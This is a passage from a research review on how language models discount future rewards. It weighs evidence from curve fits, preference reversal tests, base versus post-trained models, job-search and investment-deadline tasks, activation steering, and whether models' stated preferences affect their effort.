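
The choice of curves to compare also matters. *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that two discount functions with the same number of parameters can differ widely in the patterns they can fit. A hyperbolic function can only represent impatience that falls with delay. The constant-sensitivity function, D(t) = e^(−(at)^b), can represent impatience that falls (b < 1), stays constant, as in exponential discounting (b = 1), or rises (b > 1).

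At the middle amounts in Erdem and Ashok's data, $105 and $259, b is about 1.3, which indicates rising impatience. Neither an exponential nor a hyperbolic curve can reproduce this pattern, though a comparison of only those two would still select one as the better fit.

### Does a hyperbolic curve mean patience?

Mazeika and colleagues take hyperbolic discounting in larger models to imply that these models "place considerable weight on future value". The shape of a curve alone doesn't support this, because the weight also depends on k:

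| Delay | Exponential, γ = 0.95 per year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 per year | Hyperbolic, k = 1 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 5 years | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 50 years | 0.077 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| 100 years | 0.006 | 0.17 | 0.010 |

The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives less weight to every reward in the next 87 years than the exponential one does. The models that Ross and colleagues described with hyperbolic curves were less patient than people.

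The claim is true in a narrower sense. If an exponential and a hyperbolic curve give the same weight to a reward one year away, the hyperbolic one gives more weight to every later reward. At long enough delays, any hyperbolic curve gives more weight than any exponential one with γ below 1. But Mazeika and colleagues asked about delays of at most five years. Using their curve to predict a model's concern for the next century assumes that the same function applies beyond that range. Within the tested range, the indifference point at 60 months would be better evidence of patience than how well a hyperbolic curve fits.

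### Moving both dates

To test for preference reversals, an experimenter has to repeat a choice, such as $50 now or $80 in four days, with both dates moved later. Ross and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues always made the sooner payment immediate, as did *EconEvals*. Their fitted curves can predict reversals only if the same discount function applies to every amount and every pair of dates, and the magnitude effect gives reason to doubt that it does.

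Tak and colleagues moved both payment dates in part of their experiment. They offered seven pairs of amounts, such as $20 and $25, due in 0 and 14 days, 14 and 28 days, or 28 and 42 days. A hyperbolic discounter with k between about 0.018 and 0.036 per day would take the $20 if it were immediate, but wait for the $25 if the payments were due in 28 and 42 days. Their fitted formula accounts for timing only through the gap between the dates, which is always 14 days, so it does not distinguish these cases. Comparing the answers across the three pairs of dates would test for preference reversals.

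*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* also puts both payments in the future. Models choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a progressively smaller sum in one week. In one example, the model switches to the later payment when the sooner one drops to 16 cents. Finding a reversal would require comparing this with a choice between a sum today and 20 cents in three weeks.

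None of these experiments reports a reversal test on a model released in 2026. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* includes GPT-5.4 among its 30 models, but its investment questions always offer payments at six months and ten years.

A person may revise an earlier choice because their preferences are time-inconsistent or because they have learned something new, such as that they need the money. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) conclude in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that experiments based on such revisions need stronger assumptions than researchers may have realized. Time inconsistency is easier to identify when the experimenter can put a price on each option. A language model with frozen weights learns nothing between separate questions, so ambiguity about why a choice changed arises mainly when the model works as an agent over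 many turns.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* studies such a case, in which agents can end an episode at any turn by claiming a reward early. It tracks how the risk of an early claim changes over time and classifies the reasons agents gave in 13,780 written deliberations. Agents that gave up early tended to give impulsive reasons, while those that gave up later more often mentioned fatigue or weighed pros and cons. This tests whether agents keep waiting, but an agent can give up without its preferences changing. An agent with a constant 2% chance of claiming the reward on any turn would claim it within 50 turns about 64% of the time. Evidence of a reversal would require the chance of claiming to rise as the early reward gets closer, with the amounts and the remaining wait held constant.

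## Where the pattern comes from: human text against later training

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) estimated that GPT-4 discounted dollars at about 119% a year. *EconEvals* later fitted a rate of 4.9% to GPT-5. The papers gave the models different questions, and GPT-5 was choosing for a user, but human writing about money can hardly have changed enough between the two studies to explain the gap. The way developers train the models, or the models' skill at arithmetic, probably matters too.

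A language model's time preferences could come from imitating how people choose, recalling published experiments, following associations between words, or doing arithmetic about interest. They could also come from post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

Human text and later training should lead a model to different answers when it chooses between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) takes this question from a 2002 review of research on discounting. In the review's example, someone prefers the $110 in this choice but would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow.

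| Source | Now or tomorrow / 30 or 31 days | What should change the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people's choices | $100 / $110, if the writers chose that way | The kind of person the prompt describes |
| Recall of experiments | $100 / $110 | Unfamiliar amounts or a new cover story |
| Word associations | Depends on the wording | The same offer in yen, or in another language |
| Interest arithmetic | $110 / $110, since no bank pays 10% a day | An interest rate stated in the prompt |
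| Post-training habits | Whatever the training examples and raters favored | Using the base model instead |

Imitation and recall predict the same answers to a famous question, so such a question cannot distinguish them. Human text and later training can also combine. For example, post-training might teach a model to calculate interest whenever it sees a choice about money, using interest rates it learned from ordinary text. Imitating human text also may not reproduce how any one person discounts, because a mixture of writers can discount differently from each of them, and people's writing does not always match their behavior. Someone who spends each month's pay at once may still advise others to save.

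### Early chat models in 22 languages

Goli and Singh offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 units of a made-up currency in one month and a larger amount 1 to 36 months after that. The larger amount included interest of 5% to 200% a year. Averaged across 22 languages, GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time and GPT-4 16% of the time.

GPT-3.5 was about as willing to wait for 5% interest as for 200%. It could compare the amounts, because it responded to them when both payments came at the same time. People wait more often when the interest is higher, and a model doing the arithmetic would too, so neither imitating people nor calculating explains these answers well. An association between "sooner" and "better", or a habit from post-training, would explain them better.

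GPT-4 did wait more often at higher interest rates, but its discount rates were far higher than people's. Its rate for dollars was 119% a year, while the studies of people that Goli and Singh cite found 4% to 30%. For Danish kroner, with the questions in Danish, GPT-4's rate was 129%, compared with 25% and 28% in two Danish studies.

The comparison across languages tested whether GPT-4 shows a pattern found in people. Earlier research had found that speakers of languages that mark the future weakly save and plan more. German is one such language, since a speaker can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while English usually requires "will" or "going to". GPT-4 likewise discounted the future less in these languages, with an estimated discount rate between 172% and 195% in the ten weakly marking languages and between 195% and 221% in the other twelve.

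This is weak evidence that GPT-4 inherited its patience from the speakers of each language. The intervals come from pooling the answers within each group, so they probably understate the uncertainty of comparing ten languages with twelve, especially since Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also ranked the languages quite differently, although both presumably learned from similar text. Even a solid difference would not show whether the models had absorbed the speakers' habits or responded to the grammar of the question.

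When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step, it chose the later payment 34.5% of the time. It became more responsive to interest, and its discount rates fell to 121–137% in languages that mark the future weakly and 130–147% in the others. Its explanations discussed urgent needs, other ways to invest the money, and risk, which it mentioned more often when the wait was longer. Writing out its reasoning evidently made interest calculations count for more in its choices, but its discount rates remained well above people's. Both models had already had post-training, so the study cannot show whether their impatience came from that or from their original training text.

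### Reasoning models and the textbook discounter

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, by Ali Mazyaki and colleagues (September 2025), tested 12 models on the choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week that ranged from 20 cents down to 13.

A model that applied an ordinary interest rate would choose to wait once the earlier payment fell to 19 cents, because a 5% gain in three weeks is far more than any savings account pays. The switching points in the explanations printed in the paper range from 19 cents down to 14. Gemini switched at 15 cents, citing the time value of money and calling a 33% return over three weeks a reasonable benchmark. Repeated for a year, that return would multiply the money more than a hundredfold. A model's mention of interest is therefore poor evidence that it used a realistic interest rate.

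DeepSeek's model switched at 14 cents in one run and 16 in another. When asked how it had reached the first answer, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had simulated a typical person. It cited David Laibson's research and described people as hyperbolic discounters. Qwen3 gave a similar explanation, and its switching point also varied between runs.

These replies show that the models can state the textbook finding, but not that it affected their choices. The explanations came after the answers, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached an answer. DeepSeek's explanation also wrongly puts the increase from 14 to 20 cents at about 30%, when it is 43%. Hyperbolic discounting does not imply any particular switching point in this task, which has only one pair of dates.

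Mazyaki and colleagues then measured how much prompts could change the models' patience. They told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the three-week discount factors implied by its answers. The largest possible difference was 0.33, between factors of 0.95 and 0.62. DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok 3 mini, a small reasoning model, came close to that maximum. The differences for the other models were much smaller, and some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

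The two reasoning models also favored later payments when playing a finance minister and earlier ones when the prompt described a national disaster. They leaned towards waiting when prompted to act as an AI assistant. But no model changed its answers systematically when the prompt placed the person in Iran, the United States or Europe. These models seem to follow a described role more readily than they reproduce differences between populations, and detailed imitation of people would require reproducing those differences.

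It is also unclear how human-like these answers were. The abstract mentions a comparison with a sample of people, but the findings cover only the models, and the discussion leaves comparison with human data to future work.

### Mathematical training and risky choices

The evidence is better on how reasoning training affects choices involving risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. One choice was between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so someone who maximizes the average payoff takes it. Other versions turned the gains into losses, changed the order of the options, or replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs.

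The models split into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Among the best-known models, the choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect payoff maximizer, while the correlations for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were below 0.5. The conversational models were only somewhat more like people, and none of the well-known models had a correlation above 0.42 with the human choices. The conversational models were also much more sensitive than the reasoning models to the order of the options and to whether the question described gains or losses.

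Ge and colleagues think training for mathematical reasoning is the likely cause, because in several pairs of related open models, the version trained for it was much closer to the payoff maximizer. They also tested Olmo 3 models after each stage of post-training. They found no systematic effect of the later stages, which use preference comparisons and reinforcement learning, so they suspect the first stage, in which the model imitates written examples. But when the gambles appeared as lists of past payoffs, the smaller Olmo reasoning model became much more decisive only after the preference stage.

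If the first stage is responsible, human text and later training differ partly in the kind of text the model imitates. A model that learns from worked solutions is still imitating text, but that text shows the writer's calculations.

The result only partly carries over to choices over time. The average payoff of a gamble can be calculated from the numbers in the question, but the present value of a delayed payment also depends on a discount rate, which the question usually leaves out. A model trained in mathematics can work out that taking $1,500 in a year instead of $1,000 now is a 50% return, but it has to get a standard for judging that return from somewhere else. Mathematical training should therefore make a model's choices over time more consistent without determining how patient the model is.

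Even the gain in consistency is uncertain, because Tak and colleagues found no orderly trade-off between delay and reward in some models, including several reasoning models.

### The same model before and after post-training

The most direct way to separate the effect of human text from that of later training is to give a base model and the assistant made from it the same choices between sooner and later rewards. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) did this as part of a set of seven psychology experiments on 35 models. The questions came from a published study of discounting and included a choice between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. Scores ran from 0 for always choosing the later option to 19 for always choosing the sooner one. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 was short-sighted, while its chat version was much more far-sighted. GPT-4 was close to the human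 average.

Post-training clearly changed the answers, but the base model may not have been impatient. In the examples from the three main sets of questions, the immediate payment is always option 1, and the model's earlier answers stay in the prompt. Base models are good at continuing patterns, and one that kept repeating "option 1" would look extremely impatient. Each model also answered the questions only once, with random variation switched off. Repeating the test with the options in random order would show how much of the difference is a preference about time.

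In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) instead tested how well models predict real people's choices. Their dataset contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, including several studies of discounting. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, and a model scores well if it assigns a high probability to what the person did. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and the effect appeared in every type of experiment.

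The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown over time. Among Qwen's instruction-tuned models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because if post-training had only made the models overconfident, their top choices would still have matched people's as often as before. Instead, they matched less often.

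Post-training can also have the opposite effect. Centaur, a model given further training on transcripts of psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even in experiments that were new to it. The effect evidently depends on what the later training rewards or demonstrates.

This is the best evidence that models learn something about human choices over time from text and then lose part of it. But predicting a choice in the middle of a transcript does not require a time preference. If a participant has taken the immediate payment in nine of the first ten questions, a model can predict the eleventh answer by continuing the pattern. A base model could have an advantage simply because it continues patterns more faithfully.

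Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people's behavior better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one of these games, players bargained over a sum of money that lost value with every round of delay, and the base model predicted better in 75 comparisons and worse in four.

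The advantage reversed when there was no history to predict from. The post-trained models predicted better by about four to one on games played once and about two to one on single choices between lotteries. Even in the long games, they predicted the first round better. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards what people ought to do, which helps in simple situations where people mostly act that way.

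A single question offering $1,000 now or $2,000 in a year resembles the lotteries, while a full discounting session resembles the repeated games. Base models might therefore predict the later answers in a session better and the first answer worse. Neither study reports this comparison for choices between sooner and later payments, though researchers could make it with transcripts like those collected by Binz and colleagues.

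The two studies of human-likeness in psychology experiments also seem to disagree. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the average distance from human behavior was 11.7% smaller for models trained on human feedback than for other models. But they compared summary measures of each model's choices with those of the average person, whereas Binz and colleagues scored how well models predicted individual people's responses. An assistant can be about as patient as the average person and still be bad at predicting which people will wait. The models Coda-Forno and colleagues tested are also several generations older.

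*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that models' attitudes to risk differ before and after post-training, and shows that further training on multiple-choice questions about risk can change them. If time preferences are as easy to change, a modest amount of financial advice in the post-training data could outweigh what a model learned in pretraining.

The claim that base models learn from text how people choose is fairly well supported, but it is much less clear that this explains how patient an assistant is. The difference between the two Llama versions and the fall in measured discount rates from GPT-4 to GPT-5 both suggest that later training or better arithmetic has a large effect on patience. None of these comparisons fits discount curves to both a base model and the assistant built from it, so the hyperbolic shape of GPT-4o's curve could have come from either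 pretraining or later training.

### Telling imitation from recall

Even when a model resembles people, it may have learned from their choices or from papers about their choices. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* also reports how two models answered the 27-item questionnaire when instructed to respond as a heroin user. The first line below gives the human results from an earlier study that used the same questions.

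| Chooser | k per day, ordinary | k per day, heroin user |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |

The instruction raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, compared with a factor of 1.9 between the two groups of people. The models reproduced much of the difference between the groups but remained far more patient than either. This could reflect imitation of real heroin users, a stereotype, or knowledge of the earlier study, which had compared heroin patients with other people on the same questions. Calculating interest does not explain the models' ordinary answers. With k = 0.0016, a chooser needs about $129 in six months to give up $100 now, far more than a bank would pay.

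Binz and colleagues found that giving the model a description of a participant, including age, nationality and any clinical diagnosis, hardly improved its predictions of that person's responses. A persona can therefore move a model's average answer in the right direction without helping it predict individuals. This fits the view that the model has learned what people say about a group, though the descriptions may simply contain little information about how a given person chooses.

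Changing the amounts in a famous question, as Ge and colleagues did with their gambles, rules out recall of the exact question but not of the general finding. A model trained on text saying that people are hyperbolic discounters can apply the idea to $83 and $91 as easily as to $100 and $110. A new cover story, such as a job search with the same structure, makes the experiment harder to recognize, but a capable model may still do so.

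A stronger test would use cases where people choose differently from what textbooks describe. Only three of Halevy's 117 students behaved like hyperbolic discounters, and a model relying on textbooks would predict many more. An experimenter could repeat the study with new students after a base model's training cutoff and have the model predict their answers. A model that predicted the actual mixture of patterns would probably have learned from how people choose, whereas one that predicted widespread hyperbolic discounting would probably be repeating the literature.

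Because Olmo's training data is public, researchers could also search it for discussions of discounting experiments and train two small models, identical except that one is trained without those documents. Before any post-training, both models would answer the same choices between dated payoffs. If their discount curves matched, recall of the experiments could not be the main source of the pattern. If only the model trained with the documents showed the hyperbolic shape, it would have learned that shape mainly from what psychologists and economists write about discounting, rather than from ordinary people's writing.

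## Stability tests: job search, deadlines and steering

If a language model has a discount function for money, that function should also predict its choices in tasks that don't look like a money questionnaire. The small models that researchers have studied most closely largely fail this test. The largest commercial models do better on a task with deadlines, but researchers have run few other tests of this kind on them.

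### A discount factor from job offers

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave language models a classic problem from economics. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit b and one job offer. The worker can accept the offered wage w and earn it every day from then on, or refuse it, keep the benefit and see a new offer the next day. The worker also has a chance p of dying each day. The prompt includes the average and spread of the wages and an instruction to maximize lifetime income.

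The more the worker cares about the future, the longer it pays to hold out. The best policy is to accept any offer above some lowest acceptable wage R, at which accepting and waiting are equally good. Let γ be the worker's daily discount factor, and let g = γ(1 − p), which combines impatience with the risk of death. Accepting R is worth R/(1 − g). Refusing it brings b today and, from tomorrow, the better of R and a new offer. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

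R − b = g/(1 − g) × E[max(w − R, 0)].

The left side is the income lost by refusing R for a day, and the right side is the discounted value of a possible better offer. Anyone who observes R can solve for g, then divide by 1 − p to get γ. For example, with a benefit of $50 and normally distributed wages that average $100 with a standard deviation of $20:

| Lowest wage accepted | Implied g per day |
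|---|---|
| $60 | 0.20 |
| $80 | 0.58 |
| $100 | 0.86 |
| $120 | 0.977 |
| $140 | 0.998 |

The models' average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Taken literally, even a factor of 0.8 per day is extreme, since it makes $1,000 in 30 days worth about $1.24 now. At Qwen3-4B's questionnaire score of k = 0.0025 per day, reported in the previous section, the same $1,000 would be worth $930. Cook and colleagues tested different models, but a gap this large suggests that the two tasks measure different things.

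The job-search prompt also rules out impatience. A worker who maximizes lifetime income values a dollar next year as much as a dollar today, provided they live to earn it, so γ should be 1. With a 1% daily chance of death, the worker in the example should refuse any offer below about $127. A model that accepts $80 has either not followed the instruction or underestimated the value of waiting.

The second explanation fits how the models responded to the risk of death. Raising that risk from 1% to 5% a day should lower the worker's minimum from $127 to about $112. In Cook and colleagues' regressions, OLMo 2 was the only model whose minimum changed detectably with the risk of death, and it rose instead of falling. All the models raised their minimum when average wages were higher. Their minimums evidently reflected wages but hardly reflected how long the worker could expect to earn them.

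### Several discount factors for one model

Nearly every model sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which fits no discount factor because it gives up both a higher income today and the chance of a better offer tomorrow. Cook and colleagues therefore first checked whether each run had a clear lowest wage it would accept, allowing for occasional slips, and then whether any discount factor could explain it.

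Many models recognized the job-search problem from the economics literature, so the tests also included disguised versions. In one, the model owns an asset that pays a dividend and receives offers to buy it in installments that continue until the market collapses. The mathematics is the same as in the job search. The last two columns of the table below give the estimated γ in typical settings where the benefit or dividend is below the average offer.

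| Model (billions of parameters) | Runs with a clear lowest wage | Runs that some γ explains | γ as asset owner | γ as job seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27) | 1,080 | 874 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24) | 1,030 | 736 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24) | 1,044 | 626 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Phi 4 (14) | 1,029 | 700 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning (14) | 758 | 324 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
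| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (14) | 618 | 273 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 (13) | 226 | 186 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7) | 134 | Almost none | – | – |

Disguising the job-search problem as a different story made Phi 4 and OLMo 2 look much more patient and Mistral Small 3.1 look much less patient. Cook and colleagues suggest that answers to the job-search version reflect textbook knowledge as well as an underlying preference, though they allow for other explanations. For instance, the disguised version also replaces the worker's death with a market collapse, and a model might react to either event for reasons unrelated to patience.

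Even within one story, the estimates for most models had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. Some of this variation followed the benefit and average wage given in the prompt, which would not affect a stable preference. Phi 4's γ fell by about 0.21 for each standard deviation increase in the benefit and rose by about 0.19 for each standard deviation increase in the average wage.

A model could produce this pattern with a simple rule of thumb: accept any offer above the average. With the $50 benefit in the example, it would appear to have g = 0.86. With an $80 benefit, it would appear to have g = 0.71, although the rule ignores the future in both cases. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rule also predicts a lower γ when wages are more spread out, and the regressions show no clear drop.

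Detailed personas explained at most about 6% of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models were more consistent, so frontier models might do better, but Cook and colleagues tested only open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on this task. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 were less consistent than the ordinary one.

### Two measurements of the same model

Different methods can give different results even for one model answering ordinary money questions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, by Ian Rios-Sialer and colleagues (June 2026), used a 27-item questionnaire on which Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B looked far more patient than people. Each item implies a value of k, the one at which someone would be indifferent between its two options. For $31 today or $85 in seven days, k is (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25 per day. The score is the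 k consistent with the most answers. Claude and Gemini scored the same as Qwen3-8B.

The questionnaire can't show whether a model discounts hyperbolically, because the scoring assumes it does. Someone who discounts exponentially and wants their money to double every 100 days would give answers that imply k = 0.007 for a seven-day delay and 0.013 for a 160-day delay. The scoring would assign them a single k and count any answers that didn't fit it as inconsistent.

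Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched for each item's indifference point directly. They kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 items. The median k was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire score, and the highest was 0.657.

The model became far less patient when it wrote a short explanation before answering. Its questionnaire score implies that it would give up $31 today for about $31.54 in a week, and the median from the search implies about $34.90. After writing out its reasoning, it refused even $620, on the grounds that money today would be useful for immediate needs. With reasoning, the search found a switching point on only ten items.

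The explanations also predict the choices poorly. In one case Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user, argued for taking $14 today and then chose to wait. In another, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 today whether the alternative was $924 or $925, but it took the $47 over $924 and waited for the $925.

Qwen3-8B's results are harder to interpret. The search found a switching point on only eight items, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switching point as a sign of extreme impatience. That can't be right for every item, because the model's questionnaire score implies that it chose to wait on more than half of them. It may sometimes prefer to wait even when waiting earns nothing extra. When it played a heroin user and reasoned before answering, it once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately.

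The heroin-user persona made Qwen3-8B less patient on the questionnaire, as real heroin users are, but more patient when the model reasoned in writing. With written reasoning, it chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 items and talked about self-control and recovery. Reasoning seems to have led the model to imitate a heroin user in recovery.

### Investments with a deadline

In a second experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the correct answer does not depend on the model's discount function. The model chooses between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also state a time horizon and ask for the option that brings the greatest benefit within it. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time.

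Each of 30 models received 960 versions of the question, which varied in the horizon, the amount, the order and labels of the options, and the surrounding story. This table shows how often four of them chose the ten-year investment.

| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
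| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose an investment that could not pay out in time. It usually picked whichever option came first, so the even split doesn't mean it judged the options to be close. With a two-year horizon, swapping the order changed its answer every time. The older Qwen3-4B shifted steadily towards the ten-year investment as the horizon grew, as if a longer horizon made a long-term investment sound more suitable.

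Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the deliverable option 95–100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models use a fixed rule, choosing the short investment whenever the horizon is under ten years. But a model that checks delivery dates would also switch at ten years, when the long investment pays out. Moving that payout to eight years would help separate the two explanations, because a model that checks the dates would then switch at eight.

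Passing the deadline test doesn't guarantee a stable preference when there is no deadline. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year investment 62% of the time overall, but 100% of the time when the short investment came first and 23% when it came second. Its apparent mild preference for waiting therefore depended mostly on the order of the options.

GPT-5.4 is unstable in a different way. With no stated horizon, it chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months only 62.5% of the time, although waiting earns about 18% a year. In the *EconEvals* questions on saving, the earlier GPT-5 was willing to wait for about 5% a year. Part of this gap may come from the change of model, and part may come from the difference between investing as the head of a household and advising a user.

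### Locating and steering the choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the part of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that makes such choices. The model passes text through 36 layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers called activations. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

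In one example, the two prompts differ only in a sentence that sets an eight-month horizon. With the sentence, the model chooses $20,000 in six months, and without it, $500,000 in ten years. Let y be how strongly the model favors the six-month option. The effect of copying activations from the first run into the second is

recovery = (y_patched − y_without)/(y_with − y_without),

which is 0 if the copy does nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of the missing sentence. When they copied the activations entering a single layer, just before the answer, recovery rose from about 0.1 at layer 20 to about 1 at layer 24. Over those layers, the model had apparently carried the information about the deadline from the earlier sentence to the place where it chooses.

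Across many prompts, four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, which make up more than half of the model, although one component of layer 24 stood out. A simple classifier could also use activations from many of these layers to detect accumulated errors in a chain of reasoning, so the region isn't devoted to time. Much of the patching evidence comes from adding or changing a deadline, so it shows where a deadline affects the choice, which may not be where the model stores anything like a discount rate.

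To steer the model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues took 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. They could then add the resulting direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model was running. Adding it made long-term answers more probable. At the best setting, their average probability per token rose 3.4-fold relative to that of short-term answers. The paper describes this as a change in odds, but we can't work out from a per-token average how much more often the model would choose the long-term option.

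The direction also changed what the model wrote. Asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model stressed resilience and shared purpose when steered one way and deadlines and urgency when steered the other. At the strongest setting tested, the output became incoherent. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, even though a classifier was best at telling short-term from long-term answers at layer 26.

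These tests did not estimate a discount rate, so it is unknown whether a steered model would accept a smaller premium for waiting. A model that talks more about the long term could still prefer $1,000 now to $2,000 in a year. The steering results also come from one small model. Patching gave similar results at about the same relative depth in other Qwen3 models, but these all belong to one family.

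### Risk and patience along the same direction

Steering models' attitude to risk did change their discount rates in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025). Leng and Nguyen found a direction in several models' activations that ordered their choices between lotteries from cautious to risk-seeking. Steering a model towards risk-seeking lowered the discount rate implied by its choices over time, and steering it towards caution raised it, whereas they report that more cautious people tend to be more patient. Steering along this direction had only a weak effect on how models shared money with others.

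This makes sense if a model treats a later payment as uncertain. A cautious model would then avoid waiting for the same reason it avoids a gamble, as in the theory that discounting is a response to danger, and its measured discount rate would partly reflect its attitude to risk. If so, the effect should shrink when the prompt makes the later payment as certain as the immediate one.

But the direction might instead represent a preference for large sums. The risky option in a lottery usually has the biggest prize, and the later option in a discounting question is usually the larger one. Choices about bills could help separate the two explanations. If steering makes a model more patient, it should choose to pay $50 now rather than $80 next year, whereas a model steered toward large numbers might choose the $80.

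Cook and colleagues tried to steer the job-search models with one direction for patience and another for risk tolerance. The risk direction moved Phi 4's γ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. They found no clear difference between the two directions, so they could not tell whether a model was using patience or risk tolerance. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) instead fitted directions for an earlier Gemma model to that model's choices between gambles. A patience direction could be fitted the same way, using choices between dated payments rather than words such as "patient".

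### Does a preference make the model try harder?

Even a stable discount curve might describe only how a model answers questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models try harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from different countries or enacting different policies. The choices were orderly, as in Mazeika and colleagues' work. A ranking fitted to some of them predicted an average of 94% of the rest.

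The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that writing quality could change.

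| Entry | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, even when the gaps in the ranking were larger. A direct instruction did improve the work, so the models were not already doing their best. Harmful outcomes made the writing worse, which suggests the models hadn't overlooked the outcomes. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

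So orderly choices alone don't show that a model wants what it chooses. Under GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve, $1,000 today is worth more than $1,000 in five years, but it doesn't follow that GPT-4o would work harder for the earlier payment. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test delayed money or the latest frontier models. Their method would suit the question well, since an experimenter could promise the same sum at different delays and compare the quality of the work.

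*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that models choose the tasks they rate as more motivating, and that these ratings correlate strongly with effort and performance. But the models were rating different tasks, so a high rating could partly be a prediction that the model will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what the model would achieve by succeeding.

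Preferences can also affect behavior without changing effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An agent that runs a shop acts largely by making choices, such as whether to sell stock now or hold it for a better price. Its discounting would affect the business through those choices, even if the promise of an early profit never made it work harder.
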